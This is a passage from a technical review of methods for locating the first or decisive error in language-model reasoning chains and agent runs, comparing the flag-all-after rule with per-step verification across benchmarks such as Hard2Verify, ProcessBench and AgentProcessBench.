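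Across seven sets of failed runs, TRAJDEBUG found the exact step 34.1% of the time on average, compared with 25.7% when the same model simply read the log.

### Rerunning the agent from each step

All these labels depend on a person or model reading a log and imagining what would have happened otherwise. Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, instead measured it by restarting the agent partway through its own failed runs:

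1. Rebuild the exact state of the agent's files after step t.
2. Give the agent its own history up to that point, and let it continue with whatever remains of its 100-step budget.
3. Repeat this many times, and count how often the result passes the task's tests.

The success rate is an estimate of V(t), the "prefix value" after step t. V(0) is the agent's usual success rate on the task, and V is 0 at the end of a failed run. The drop at each step is

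Δ(t) = V(t − 1) − V(t).

On a failed run, the drops add up to V(0), so one can divide the blame among several steps. The researchers call the step with the largest drop the decisive step. In the mailing run, this is step 4, which accounts for 45 of the 70 percentage points lost. They define the point of no return as the earliest step from which they are 95% confident that the success rate stays below 15%.

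Their agent used Qwen3.6-27B, an open model, and attempted 150 software tasks eight times each. It always solved 77 and never solved 28. The researchers took failures from the 21 tasks that it solved two to six times, because the chance of success can't fall much during a run on a task that the agent almost never solves. They could replay 47 of these failures exactly. They restarted each eight times at regular intervals, then sampled more heavily wherever the success rate seemed to fall. This took 15,576 continuations, or about 331 per failure.

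The decisive step came a median of 28% of the way through the run. In 35 of the 47 runs, it came no later than the agent's first code edit. The point of no return came a median of six steps after the decisive step.

The decisive step also tended to look harmless. In 81% of cases the agent was only reading something, but reads made up 75% of all steps anyway. In one run, the agent was fixing the spacing of figures in a plotting library. At step 6 it ran a file search, just after wrongly deciding which part of the code contained the bug. The success rate fell from 9 in 32 to 0 in 32. Three model judges attributed the failure to step 17, where the agent first stated the wrong diagnosis in full. A fourth attributed it to step 49, a test run that had passed.

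The judges were GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.5 and o3, all from OpenAI. They used the first-mistake prompt that Rahman and colleagues wrote for TRAVERSE. On the 47 failures, the judges named a step as the first mistake 162 times and found no mistake 26 times.

| Where the judges placed the first mistake | Labels |
|---|---|
| Before the decisive drop | 67 |
| At the decisive drop | 7 |
| After it, but no later than the point of no return | 45 |
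| After the point of no return | 43 |

A checker that used these labels with the flag-all-after rule would start flagging too late to include the decisive step in 88 of the 162 cases (54%), and too early in another 67. A human annotator who labelled 30 of the failures did no better, placing 18 of 23 labels after the decisive drop.

For 66% of the judges' labels, success didn't fall at the labelled step. Shen and colleagues combine these with the labels that came after the drop, and interpret the resulting 81% as symptoms. That seems too broad, because an early labelled step that didn't reduce success looks more like a harmless slip, such as the miscount in the mailing run.

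The difference matters to someone deciding where to restart an agent. Expected success rose from 44% to 57% when agents were restarted as soon as a fresh attempt had clearly better prospects than continuing. Restarting at the step a judge had labeled lowered expected success by 3 to 8 points, partly because the GPT-6 judges also found mistakes in eight of ten successful runs.

### What a success curve can miss

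The decisive step is hard to locate even with hundreds of continuations. In simulations based on the measured curves, the full procedure found the exact step 28% of the time and came within three steps 47% of the time. So the judges may be more accurate than their seven exact matches suggest. The test for a drop at a labelled step is noisy too. With 16 continuations on each side and a success rate near 30%, the difference has a standard error of about 16 percentage points, enough to hide a small drop.

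In 30 of the 47 failures, no step accounted for half of the loss. Shen and colleagues call this erosion, and it resembles the failures in TRAVERSE that had no single turning point. Naming one decisive step in such a run is somewhat arbitrary.

A success curve also depends on the agent's habits. Suppose an agent chooses the wrong date column in nine out of ten attempts. Its chance of success is already low before it chooses, so the curve drops only slightly when it makes the mistake, even though correcting the mistake would save the run. The decisive *step* of Shen and colleagues is therefore the one where the agent did unusually badly by its own standards. This is not quite the same as a decisive *error*, and the step may contain no obvious error.

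The main results held for a second, weaker agent. Across 60 failures, the median decisive step came 27% of the way through the run. At 63% of the labelled steps the researchers tested, success didn't fall.

Human labels in other work suggest that the cause comes later. Qi and colleagues report that critical errors in their benchmark of 486 failures often come in the middle or late in a run, because agents gather information before they make important decisions. Their tasks are partly different but also include long software tasks. The difference in timing may arise because readers tend to place the error where the agent acts on a wrong idea, while a success curve falls when the agent adopts the idea.

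### Why the symptom gets the blame

An error often looks worse in the steps that follow than in the step where the agent made it. Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call this "downstream contamination". In one of their examples, a wrong click at step 12 takes a browsing agent to an irrelevant page, and its failed attempts to recover look more suspicious than the click. SOAP therefore gives each step an error score, uses a language model's attention patterns to estimate which earlier steps that step drew on, and adds some of its score to theirs.

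*The Error You See Is Not the Error You Made* addresses the same problem in written reasoning. Its method, PRO, checks whether each step follows from what came before and whether it can support the next step. If a step passes the first check but fails the second, PRO splits that part of the chain into smaller pieces and checks again. It treats the earliest remaining problem as a possible symptom and lists up to five possible sources. It then rewrites each source, tests whether the rewrite removes the inconsistency, and chooses the most plausible one.

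The table compares PRO with a method that checks only forwards. It shows how often each found the first error in flawed chains.

| Model | Grade-school maths, forwards only | Grade-school maths, PRO | Medical, forwards only | Medical, PRO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 68.1% | 68.1% | 27.6% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 71.0% | 76.8% | 28.9% | 38.2% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 79.7% | 80.7% | 33.8% | 42.2% |
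| Llama-3.3-70B | 68.6% | 70.5% | 12.4% | 27.1% |

PRO helped little on the mathematics and much more on the medical chains, where the researchers had planted the errors. But it also passed fewer of the medical chains that had no errors, by 2 to 11 percentage points. In a structured arithmetic task, PRO was slightly worse than the forward method on the smallest problems and about ten points better on the largest, which fits the idea that symptoms appear further from their source in longer chains.

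The final search for the source is essential. With Qwen2.5-32B, the full method found 68.1% of first errors in the mathematics chains. Without that search, it found 44.9%, less than the 56.3% it found with all three main components removed.

In a medical example, the chain explains why a ten-year-old boy has diabetes. Step 2 makes an unsupported causal claim. Steps 3 and 4 make plausible points about genetic risk and immune cells. Step 5 then refers to "furosemide-producing beta cells", although beta cells produce insulin and furosemide is a drug. The forward method traced the failure to step 5, and PRO traced it to step 2. Flagging everything from step 5 onward would miss the source, but starting at step 2 would also flag two steps that may be fine.

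### Fatal and recoverable errors in proofs

Mathematical proofs have harmless slips too. In *ADVANCEDMATHBENCH*, Kong, Wu and colleagues (2026) had experts annotate 888 model-written proofs. The annotation wasn't limited to the first error, because the earliest local problem doesn't always decide whether a proof is valid. The experts distinguished fatal errors, which invalidate the overall argument, from recoverable errors, which need only a small correction or an extra justification and leave the main strategy intact.

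One of the proofs is meant to show that a circle has the shortest perimeter of any curve enclosing a given area. Step 5 mixes up two sign conventions, which can be fixed. The error at step 9 is fatal because the proof shows that any shortest curve must be a circle but never shows that a shortest curve exists. The flag-all-after rule starts flagging at step 5, and someone who fixed only that step would still have an invalid proof.

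Kong and colleagues still use a cutoff. The experts record recoverable errors only up to the first fatal one and don't have to label errors after it. This puts the cutoff where the argument actually fails, which makes more sense than stopping at a notation slip. However, the benchmark counts a proof as incorrect even if its only errors are recoverable.

Model verifiers can reject valid proofs over small matters. GPT-5.5 rejected 95 valid proofs, 94 of them because it was too strict, often about conventional omissions or harmless notation. Under the flag-all-after rule, one such objection near the beginning of a valid proof would also flag everything after it.

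### When the first error is the right one to blame

Blaming the first error gives the same answer as the counterfactual test when it is the only error in a failed run, or when the failure follows from it and nothing else would have ruined the result. The fraction problem is an example, because correcting the expansion in step 4 gives the right numerator. The version of the pens solution that stops at 138.60 is another. Straightforward calculations often have this structure, which helps explain why looking for the first error seems so natural in mathematics.

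The first error may not be the one that caused the failure if the model repairs it, never uses its result, or later makes an independent error that would have ruined the task anyway. All of these have more chances to happen in long agent runs.

A person can rule out many harmless slips as the cause of a failure without rerunning anything, by checking whether the agent repaired the error and whether any later step used the result. In the airline run, these checks rule out the flight search at step 9. They don't settle step 13, where the agent left a $30 insurance fee out of its calculations and carried the mistake into later estimates. For that step, one has to ask whether the upgrade would have worked if the agent had included the fee. It wouldn't have, because the airline's rules didn't allow upgrading only one flight, regardless of price.

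## What does a misplaced flag cost in a long chain?

Checkers often flag the wrong step, and the flag-all-after rule then mislabels other steps too. If the first error is at step 30 but the checker flags step 12, the rule marks 18 correct steps as wrong. If the checker flags step 40 instead, the rule marks the error and the nine steps after it as correct. Under prefix correctness, the number of wrong labels always equals the distance between the flagged step and the first error.

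### How one false alarm grows

Suppose a verifier judges each step separately and flags a correct step with probability a. Suppose also that its verdicts are independent, so a false alarm on one step makes a false alarm on another neither more nor less likely. If the first error is at step t, the verifier has t − 1 chances to raise a false alarm before reaching it. The probability that it raises none is

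(1 − a)^(t − 1).

With a = 2%, this is 83% when t = 10 and 56% when t = 30. So even a verifier that never misses an error triggers the rule too early in 44% of the chains whose first error is at step 30.

Now take a chain of 50 steps that are all correct. The verifier flags at least one of them with probability 1 − 0.98^50, or 64%. This figure is the same for the rule and for per-step verification, but the damage is different. Under the rule, step i gets a mark if the verifier raised a false alarm anywhere in steps 1 to i, which has probability 1 − (1 − a)^i. Adding this up over n steps gives the average number of wrongly marked steps:

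n − (1 − a)(1 − (1 − a)^n)/a.

For n = 50 and a = 2%, the rule wrongly marks 18.8 steps on average. Per-step verification wrongly marks na, or 1.0.

When false alarms are very rare, the formula is close to a·n(n + 1)/2. Doubling a chain's length then roughly quadruples the number of wrongly marked steps under the rule, but only doubles it under per-step verification.

To keep false flags to 5% of correct 50-step chains, a verifier has to meet a demanding standard. It can wrongly flag only about 0.1% of correct steps, since a = 1 − 0.95^(1/50) ≈ 0.001.

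Chen and colleagues found a real case of this growth with ReasonDiag, a tool that passes an error only to steps that depend on it. A model had correctly stated that any sum of consecutive integers is a difference of two triangular numbers. The tool's fact-checker found a similar but different claim online and treated it as a refutation, which set off a run of 18 flagged steps. The same chain had another run of 98 flagged steps, and only about 8% of all its flags were right. Across all 13 test chains, inherited flags made up 44% of the false alarms. The flag-all-after rule would also have flagged any later step that didn't use the statement.

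### What the rule gains in return

The rule can also compensate for a verifier that misses errors. Suppose ten successive steps count as wrong, perhaps because nine of them inherit the error in the first, and the verifier catches each with probability 0.6. Per-step verification marks 60% of them on average. Under the rule, once the verifier catches one, every later step is marked automatically. The chance of a mark is therefore 60% for the first step, 84% for the second and 94% for the third, and the rule marks about 93% of the ten on average.

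The number of correct steps before the first error determines whether this gain outweighs the false alarms. The table combines the two calculations for a = 2% and a chain that ends with ten wrong steps.

| Correct steps before the error | Correct steps wrongly marked: rule | Per-step | Wrong steps caught: rule | Per-step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 9.4 | 6.0 |
| 20 | 3.7 | 0.4 | 9.6 | 6.0 |
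| 40 | 12.8 | 0.8 | 9.7 | 6.0 |

In a short chain, the rule catches three more wrong steps with almost no extra false alarms. With about 20 correct steps before the error, the extra catches and extra false alarms roughly cancel out. Beyond that, the rule does more harm than good if missed errors and false alarms matter equally. This example also favours the rule, because every step after the first error is wrong. In the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, most steps after the first error were locally correct.

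### When verdicts go wrong together

Real verdicts aren't independent. A verifier that misreads a problem may wrongly flag many steps in that solution but make no mistakes on another. In the extreme case, it flags every step of 2% of correct chains and no steps of the others. Its false-alarm rate per step is still 2%, but only 2% of correct 50-step chains get a flag, compared with 64% if verdicts were independent. The rule and per-step verification then both wrongly mark an average of 1.0 step per correct chain.

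But this kind of dependence also removes the rule's advantage. If a verifier either catches all ten wrong steps or misses all ten, the rule catches 60% of them on average, the same as per-step verification. The rule helps most when the verifier's errors are independent across steps, which is also when false alarms build up fastest.

Most real verifiers are probably somewhere in between. Suppose the per-step false-alarm rate a is 4% for half of all correct chains and zero for the rest. About 43% of correct 50-step chains then get a flag, and the rule wrongly marks 14.6 steps on average, still far more than 1.0. Dependence can also increase the share of correct chains that get a flag. If a chain never has more than one false alarm, a rate of 2% per step is enough to put a flag on every correct 50-step chain. We can therefore infer very little from the per-step rate about how many chains will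 get a false flag, and it is better to measure this directly.

### Why a threshold from short chains fails on long ones

Suppose someone adjusts a verifier's threshold until it flags only 5% of correct five-step chains. If its verdicts on the steps are independent, it will flag about 40% of correct 50-step chains at the same threshold, because it has ten times as many chances to be wrong (1 − 0.95^10 ≈ 0.40).

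In an early test of mistake-finding, *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues introduced BIG-Bench Mistake, a set of 2,186 chains in which Google's PaLM 2 does simple tasks such as sorting words or tracking swapped objects. They asked models to find the first mistake, mainly by reading the whole chain at once or by answering yes or no for each step.

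The longest chains, averaging 24.5 steps, were for a task about closing brackets in the right order. GPT-4-Turbo passed 96% of the chains without a mistake when it read them whole, but only 30% when it judged them step by step. On chains with a mistake, judging step by step raised its accuracy from 7% to 28%. Tyen and colleagues suggest that each extra call gives the model another chance to report a mistake, even when there is none.

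If the mistake-free bracket chains were of average length, a 30% pass rate implies a false-alarm rate of about 5% per step. On the object-tracking chains, which average 5.4 steps, GPT-4-Turbo passed 77.5%, which implies almost the same rate. So the same 5% rate would look tolerable on short chains and terrible on long ones. The close match is partly luck, since the samples are small and the implied rates for the other three tasks range from about 2% to 17%.

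ProcessBench provides less clear evidence. Zheng and colleagues tuned the threshold of one PRM, Skywork-PRM-7B, on grade-school problems, where correct solutions average 5.1 steps. Its F1 score was 70.8 on those problems but only 22.9 on an olympiad set, where correct solutions average 8.7 steps. By the formula, that increase in length would raise false flags only from 5% to about 8% of correct chains, so most of the drop must have other causes, such as harder mathematics. The PRM that Zheng and colleagues trained didn't need a tuned threshold, and its score also fell, from 68.2 to 50.7.

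A better approach is to set the threshold using whole runs. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2025) does this for agents, where nobody knows in advance how many steps a run will take. After each step, the method estimates how much more likely the verifier's scores so far would be in a failed run than in a successful one. To set the threshold, it finds the highest value this estimate reaches in each of a set of successful runs, and puts the threshold high enough that only a chosen share of such runs would ever cross it. This accounts for the length of the runs and any dependence between verdicts.

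One test on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require information from several sources, allowed false alarms on up to 40% of successful runs. Stopping a run whenever the verifier's score fell below 0.4 gave false alarms on 60% of successful runs. E-valuator gave false alarms on 31% and still caught 78% of the failed runs, compared with 84% for the simple threshold. On a set of medical questions, the simple threshold stayed within its limit.

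For a limit of 5%, the method needs at least 116 successful runs to learn from, and they should resemble the runs it will later monitor. Its alarm means the run will probably fail, not that the current step is wrong. The evidence may take several steps to accumulate, so using the alarm as t could make the rule start too late.

### Where real flags land

So far the main danger has been a flag that comes too early, but late flags were more common in the physics study by Yeadon and colleagues. They had eight language models read complete solutions and name the first false step. The table shows the results for the 107 solutions that contained a false step.

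| Position of the flag | Without the correct answer | With the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| No located error | 38.3% | 16.5% |
| Too early | 14.7% | 11.0% |
| Exact | 26.1% | 37.9% |
| Too late | 20.9% | 34.7% |

Giving the models the correct answer made them much better at noticing that something was wrong, cutting the misses by more than half. But many of the extra flags landed after the first error, and the share of late flags rose from 20.9% to 34.7%. The answer hardly helped the models locate the error once they had noticed a problem. When they named a step, it was the right one 42% of the time without the answer and 45% with it.

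This makes sense, because a wrong final answer proves there is an error but doesn't show where it is. Yeadon and colleagues suggest that the models may have worked backwards from the conclusion, although the experiment can't establish this. A late flag may also mark a consequence of the error instead of the error itself. When a solution reached the right answer despite a false step, supplying the answer didn't appear to help the models detect the error.

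When a model sees the answer also matters. Models that judged a solution before seeing the answer and could then revise their verdict found the exact step 41.8% of the time, the best result of any method in the study.

When the researchers gave models error-free solutions and told them that a different, incorrect answer was known to be correct, the share of solutions the models flagged rose by 58 percentage points. In 83% of the new false alarms, the models blamed a step in the middle of the reasoning. The flag-all-after rule would then mark everything from that step through the correct final answer as wrong. This could easily happen in practice, since 16 of the 99 questions the researchers examined closely had a faulty reference answer.

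On average, judging one step at a time worked worse than reading the whole solution, even without the correct answer. The models found the exact step 19.6% of the time and missed 42.2% of faulty solutions. The share of sound solutions they passed ranged from 17.8% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash to 96.7% for Claude Fable 5.

Fable 5 did no worse on correct solutions when it judged them step by step than when it read them whole, so false alarms don't have to build up much in solutions of this length. The faulty solutions typically had 10 to 12 steps. If the correct ones were about as long and the verdicts on each step were independent, Fable 5's false-alarm rate was about 0.3% per step. At that rate, it would flag about 15% of correct 50-step chains.

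### How precisely can people locate the first error?

These results count a flag as exact if it matches a human-approved label, so they depend on the labels being reliable, which they are for simple tasks. In BIG-Bench Mistake, at least three people labelled each chain for four of the five tasks, and a program labelled most of the bracket chains. The people's agreement ranged from 0.979 to 0.998 on Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance and equals 1 when agreement is perfect. They had no special expertise, but they needed little. In *Can large language models identify and correct their mistakes?*, an article about the work, Tyen (2024) describes the errors as "simple and unambiguous".

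In one example, PaLM 2 sorts *hypochlorite*, *ponderosa*, *phone* and *credulity* alphabetically. In step 4 it leaves out *hypochlorite*, an obvious mistake. In step 5 it restores the word and orders all four correctly, so the flag-all-after rule would mark a correct answer wrong even with the correct value of t. Tyen and colleagues used the rule when they trained small mistake-finding models. Their annotators had stopped at the first mistake and data was scarce, so the researchers counted all later steps as incorrect.

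GPT-4 found the right position in only 53% of all the chains with its best method, but newer models do much better. *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?* (von Recum, Girrbach and Akata, 2026) reports that OpenAI's o3 reached 82.7% to 92.0% on four of the tasks and 64.3% on word sorting. Exact positions are therefore a reasonable target when a task has clear rules and each step does one small thing.

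People agree much less on hard problems. In the physics pilot, annotators chose the same step only 43.4% of the time and came within one step of each other only 64.3% of the time. In the main study, physicists worked separately from a pair of language models that debated each solution. When the physicists and the models both named a step, they named the same one 51.4% of the time.

Mathematicians have similar trouble. Zheng and colleagues started with three experts for each solution and added up to two more until three agreed. Among the faulty solutions they kept, the first three experts all agreed on 67% of the grade-school ones but only 48% of those in the hardest set, even with a reference solution to consult. For solutions without an error, the figures were 96% and 80%. The benchmark excludes about 30% of all solutions, nearly always because too few experts agreed. The published positions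 are therefore the ones that experts found easier to agree on, and disagreement is probably worse in ordinary use.

Judging whether each step is right seems easier than finding the first wrong one. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a test set of medical reasoning, reports that two physicians agreed on 84.7% of step labels, with a kappa of 0.69. Both had seen the same suggested labels, which may have raised their agreement. In AgentProcessBench, the best model was right on 81.6% of steps but found the first error only 65.8% of the time. Fan and colleagues suggest that when errors spread, their source is harder to identify. A simpler reason is that the model must pass every step before the error and then flag the error itself, so a single wrong verdict up to that point is enough to fail.

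Unclear labels explain only some of the poor results in the physics study. On 19 solutions where the physicists, the debating models and the final label all agreed, the eight models found the exact step 38% of the time without the answer and 63% with it, compared with 26% and 38% overall. However, those 19 solutions probably contained unusually clear errors.

Most of the wrong flags were also more than one step from the label. Accepting flags within one step raised the models' score by 11 percentage points when they worked without the answer, but it would have raised the score of randomly placed flags by 14. Judges are less precise on long agent runs, where even GPT-5.5 came within three steps of the first mistake in only about half of the flawed software runs.

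A misplaced flag produces one wrong label for each step it is off. Being off by one step is minor in a 50-step chain and well within the range of human disagreement, but being off by 20 steps produces 20 wrong labels, all marked with the same confidence as the rest. On simple tasks, readers can treat t as an exact position. On hard problems, it is better to treat it as a rough location and check several steps on either side, especially earlier ones if the checker knew the correct answer.

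## How does the rule compare with checking every step?

Suppose two checkers both find the first error in a chain. One then flags every later step, while the other judges each later step on its own. They may disagree about most of the chain, and which one looks more accurate depends on the scoring method and on what counts as wrong in the reference labels.

### What the scores measure

Researchers mainly use four scores:

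- Exact match is the share of flawed solutions in which the checker picks the right step as the first error.
- ProcessBench's F1 combines exact match with the share of error-free solutions that the checker passes.
- Step accuracy is the share of all steps on which the checker's verdict agrees with the label.
- Balanced F1 combines the share of correct steps that the checker passes with the share of wrong steps that it flags.

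Both F1 scores are harmonic means. For two shares a and b, the score is 2ab/(a + b), which is low whenever either share is low. A checker that passes 90% of error-free solutions and finds 30% of first errors gets 45%, although the ordinary average is 60%. A checker that passes everything gets an F1 score of zero, but its step accuracy is 90% if nine steps in ten are correct.

ProcessBench contains 3,400 solutions to mathematics problems, from grade-school to olympiad level, in which experts labelled only the position of the first error. Its score doesn't depend on how a checker judges the later steps, so it can't show whether the rule or per-step verification judges them better.

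### The same flags can score 25% or 100%

Suppose three checkers all find the error in step 2 of the pens solution. The first applies the rule and flags steps 2 to 8, the second flags only step 2, and the third flags step 2 and the two steps that inherit its error, 4 and 5. All three get full marks for exact match. The table shows their step accuracy, then their balanced F1, under three sets of labels.

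| Steps flagged | Only new mistakes are wrong | Inherited errors are wrong too | Prefix correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 to 8 | 25%, 25% | 50%, 33% | 100%, 100% |
| 2 | 100%, 100% | 75%, 50% | 25%, 25% |
| 2, 4 and 5 | 75%, 83% | 100%, 100% | 50%, 60% |

Each checker is perfect under one set of labels. It is therefore meaningless to call one approach more accurate without naming the labels.

### Hard2Verify and its strict labels

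*Hard2Verify* (2025) is one of the few test sets in which people labelled every step of solutions to difficult problems, including the steps after the first error. Its builders took 80 problems from recent olympiads and other competitions and had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write solutions. They kept 200 solutions, with 1,860 steps in total. More than three-quarters of the solutions are for open-ended problems, so a checker can't just compare the final answer with a memorized one.

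The 52 annotators, most of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours on the labels. Each solution went through one round of labelling and three rounds of review.

Inherited errors count as wrong here because a competition solution must be entirely correct to get full marks. The middle column of labels in the table above follows this strict convention.

PRMBench, another 2025 test set with a label for every step, is larger, but a language model inserted its errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. Such errors may be easier to catch than those a model makes naturally. Mukherjee and colleagues found that GPT-4o judged 75% of steps correctly in grade-school chains with planted errors, but only 54% in chains where the model had gone wrong by itself.

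### How many later steps did the annotators mark correct?

*Hard2Verify* doesn't report how many correct steps come after a first error, which is the number needed to work out how often the rule is wrong. The annotators marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 wrong overall. The percentages in the results imply that 158 of the 200 solutions contain an error, so 622 of the wrong steps come after a first error, or about four per flawed solution. The labels are public, so anyone could count the correct steps that come after a first error.

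The nearest substitute is a rough estimate from the agent runs that Rahman and colleagues labelled, where about 70% to 80% of the steps after the first error were locally correct. That share would presumably be much lower under strict labels.

The published totals allow a break-even calculation. If the rule always started from the true first error, it would flag all 780 wrong steps, and its only mistakes would be flagging correct steps in the tail, meaning the steps after that error. GPT-5, the best model in the original tests, had a balanced F1 of 85.8 when it judged every step. The rule would beat that score if the tail contained no more than about 268 correct steps, which means that at least 70% of the tail would have to be wrong. Real checkers often miss the first error, so in practice the rule would need an even higher share of wrong steps in the tail to beat GPT-5.

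### Asking for the first error, or working it out

*Hard2Verify* also compares two ways to find the first error. Each of 23 models first gave the error's position directly, then judged every step, and the earliest step it marked wrong was taken as the first error.

Identifying the first error from the step verdicts raised balanced F1 for 12 models and lowered it for 11. The score is applied here to whole solutions, as in ProcessBench. GPT-5 rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro from 52.5 to 62.8, while ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. The builders suggest that giving the extra verdicts makes a model inspect each step more closely, which helps only if the model is good at judging steps.

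The shares behind these scores show something more specific. For the step verdicts, they follow from the averages in the paper.

| Model | Error-free solutions passed, asked directly | Passed, from step verdicts | First errors found, asked directly | Found, from step verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 78.6% | 85.7% | 62.7% | 67.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 52.4% | 81.0% | 52.5% | 51.3% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 52.4% | 90.5% | 39.9% | 42.4% |
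| Seed-OSS-36B | 88.1% | 97.6% | 30.4% | 20.3% |

All four models passed more error-free solutions when they judged every step. Gemini's whole gain came from raising fewer false alarms, and it became no better at finding errors. The set had only 42 error-free solutions, of which Gemini passed 34 instead of 22. Seed-OSS-36B became more lenient in general, so it missed more errors. Only GPT-5 clearly improved at both passing error-free solutions and finding errors.

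Under the flag-all-after rule, one false alarm can wrongly flag many correct steps, so someone who plans to use the rule may still want a verdict on every step, if only to get a better value for t. The builders recommend trying both prompts on the model being used, which seems right given how mixed the results are.

Weak verifiers fail in a different way, by marking nearly everything correct, so it hardly matters whether one flags or checks the steps after the first error. Llama-3.3-70B, asked directly, passed 97.6% of the error-free solutions and found the first error in 1.3% of the flawed ones. A PRM with 72 billion parameters scored 78.3 on ProcessBench but only 37.3 here.

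### Results from 2026 models

In *Reasoning Jury*, Wang, Singh and colleagues (2026) ran newer models on the same steps. With the original prompt, GPT-5.4 had a balanced F1 of 85.3, practically the same as GPT-5's. With their own prompt, which asks for a list of defects and the steps where each occurs, GPT-5.4 scored 83.9, Claude Opus 4.6 73.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 69.5.

The last figure is lower than Gemini 2.5 Pro's 83.1, but the prompts differ. A model that lists defects may name the step where a mistake occurs but omit the later steps that rely on it, and these omissions count as misses under strict labels. Opus 4.6's results fit this pattern, since 81.7% of the steps it flagged were wrong but it flagged only 62.5% of the wrong steps. This is only a possible explanation, because the paper doesn't separate missed mistakes from missed steps that rely on earlier mistakes.

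If this is right, flagging every step after the first error would help these models on this test, because it would mark the inherited errors that they leave out.

Wang and colleagues improved the scores by having three copies of the open model gpt-oss-120b each list defects and then debate them. Together the copies scored 82.3, compared with 69.3 for the best single copy. Most of the gain came from catching more wrong steps. Pooling everything any copy flagged generally did almost as well, but majority voting did badly because the copies rarely cited exactly the same steps. On the long chains of DeltaBench, the debating copies scored only 61.5, compared with 58.4 for Opus 4.6.

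### Why agents' first errors are harder to find than their bad steps

AgentProcessBench, Fan and colleagues' collection of agent runs, has labels for 8,509 steps. A step gets +1 if it helps, 0 if it is neutral or exploratory, and −1 if it is wrong, is harmful, or depends on an uncorrected error.

The suggested labels that the annotators could consult probably didn't sway them much. When other people relabelled 100 runs without the suggestions, they agreed with the original labels on 84% of steps.

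The best of 20 models, a reasoning version of Gemini 3 Flash, is the one that labelled 81.6% of steps correctly but got the first error right in only 65.8% of runs. To get a run right, it had to pick the same first −1 as the annotators, or agree with them that there was none. If the gap arises because every verdict up to the first error has to be right, it should widen as runs get longer. The results for the four kinds of task fit that explanation well:

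| Task set | Average steps per run | Steps right | First errors right | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA (questions that need several sources) | 3.6 | 75.8% | 70.4% | 5.4 |
| GAIA (web and file research) | 6.5 | 79.7% | 65.2% | 14.5 |
| BFCL (multi-step tool use) | 10.4 | 81.8% | 64.0% | 17.8 |
| τ²-Bench (customer service) | 14.2 | 83.4% | 63.6% | 19.8 |

As runs get longer, the model judges single steps slightly better but finds the first error less often. With only four task sets, which also differ in the kind of task, we can't be sure that length is the cause. Still, anyone who applies the flag-all-after rule to a 14-step run relies on the model to find the first error, which it does less well than judging single steps.

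Annotators marked 47% of the steps in failed τ²-Bench runs and 64% of those in failed BFCL runs as correct, even though they carried errors forward to later steps. These shares include steps before the first error, which the rule doesn't flag, so they aren't the rule's error rate.

### Has anyone tested the two side by side?

There doesn't seem to be a study that compares the flag-all-after rule with per-step verification on the same outputs and labels. One could easily do this with existing data by taking a model's verdicts on every step of Hard2Verify, making a copy in which every step after the first flag is also flagged, and scoring both versions.

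The closest available comparison is a small experiment by Fan and colleagues. They had models label the steps of eight attempts at each GAIA task, then used the labels and the models' predictions of success to choose one attempt. The models carried errors forward to dependent steps in one version and judged each step independently in the other.

| Model that labelled the steps | Success with errors carried forward | Success with independent judgments |
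|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 49.1% | 52.8% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning version | 64.2% | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.5% | 52.8% |

Carrying errors forward helped two of the three models. The researchers conclude that it is useful when the model can reliably recognise a cascade. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 53 tasks, which would make the differences two, seven and three tasks. The experiment also tests a milder policy than the flag-all-after rule, since the flags stop when the agent recovers. It measures how well the labels help to choose an attempt, not whether they are correct. The results are mild evidence that inherited errors are worth marking, but little evidence for or against marking every step after the first error.

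### Checking a step only against what it uses

One compromise is to link each step to its premises and treat an error as inherited only by the steps that depend on it. Mukherjee and colleagues tested a method that does this, the one that flagged three steps of the pens solution, on reasoning chains from four sets of mathematics problems. They compared it with a simpler method in which a model was given all the earlier steps and classified the next one as correct, mistaken or an "accumulation error" (an inherited error).

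The table shows the share of each kind of step that two models identified correctly in grade-school chains with wrong answers.

| Model and method | Correct steps | Steps with their own mistake | Accumulation errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, all earlier steps | 96.8% | 60.9% | 12.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B, premises only | 88.8% | 75.3% | 57.5% |
| GPT-4o, all earlier steps | 95.8% | 48.2% | 13.2% |
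| GPT-4o, premises only | 94.2% | 55.1% | 44.9% |

Models that saw everything recognised only about one in eight inherited errors. This is the paper's strongest evidence for the rule, although the researchers don't use it that way. If the rule starts from the true first error, it catches every inherited error without recognising any of them. The premise method catches only about half but flags fewer sound steps.

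The shorter context may not fully explain the improvement. The premise method also splits the job into smaller tasks, which could have helped, while the simpler method asks one question with several possible answers. The reference labels came from another model, o1-preview, and the authors disagreed with five of the 71 error labels they checked.

Small models can judge steps less accurately when they see only the premises they picked. On grade-school chains without errors, Llama 3.1 8B judged 65.4% of steps correctly this way, compared with 91.9% when it saw everything. If a model leaves out a necessary premise, a correct step may look unsupported.

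Fang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Graph of Verification*, avoid this problem by not looking for the smallest set of premises. For ordinary written solutions, they show the model one paragraph at a time, along with all the paragraphs it has already accepted, and stop at the first error. On ProcessBench's competition problems, this raised the F1 of Qwen2.5-32B from 49.4 to 72.7. They give 66.5 for the premise method with the same model, a figure they took from its authors' replies to reviewers.

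Much of the benefit may therefore come from judging one small thing at a time. Fang and colleagues demonstrate this with a task that starts with a row of numbers and adds each neighbouring pair to make the next row, until one number remains. Eight starting numbers require 28 additions. Qwen2.5-72B's F1 for finding a wrong addition was 49.5 when it read all the additions at once and 98.1 when it checked each one without seeing the others.

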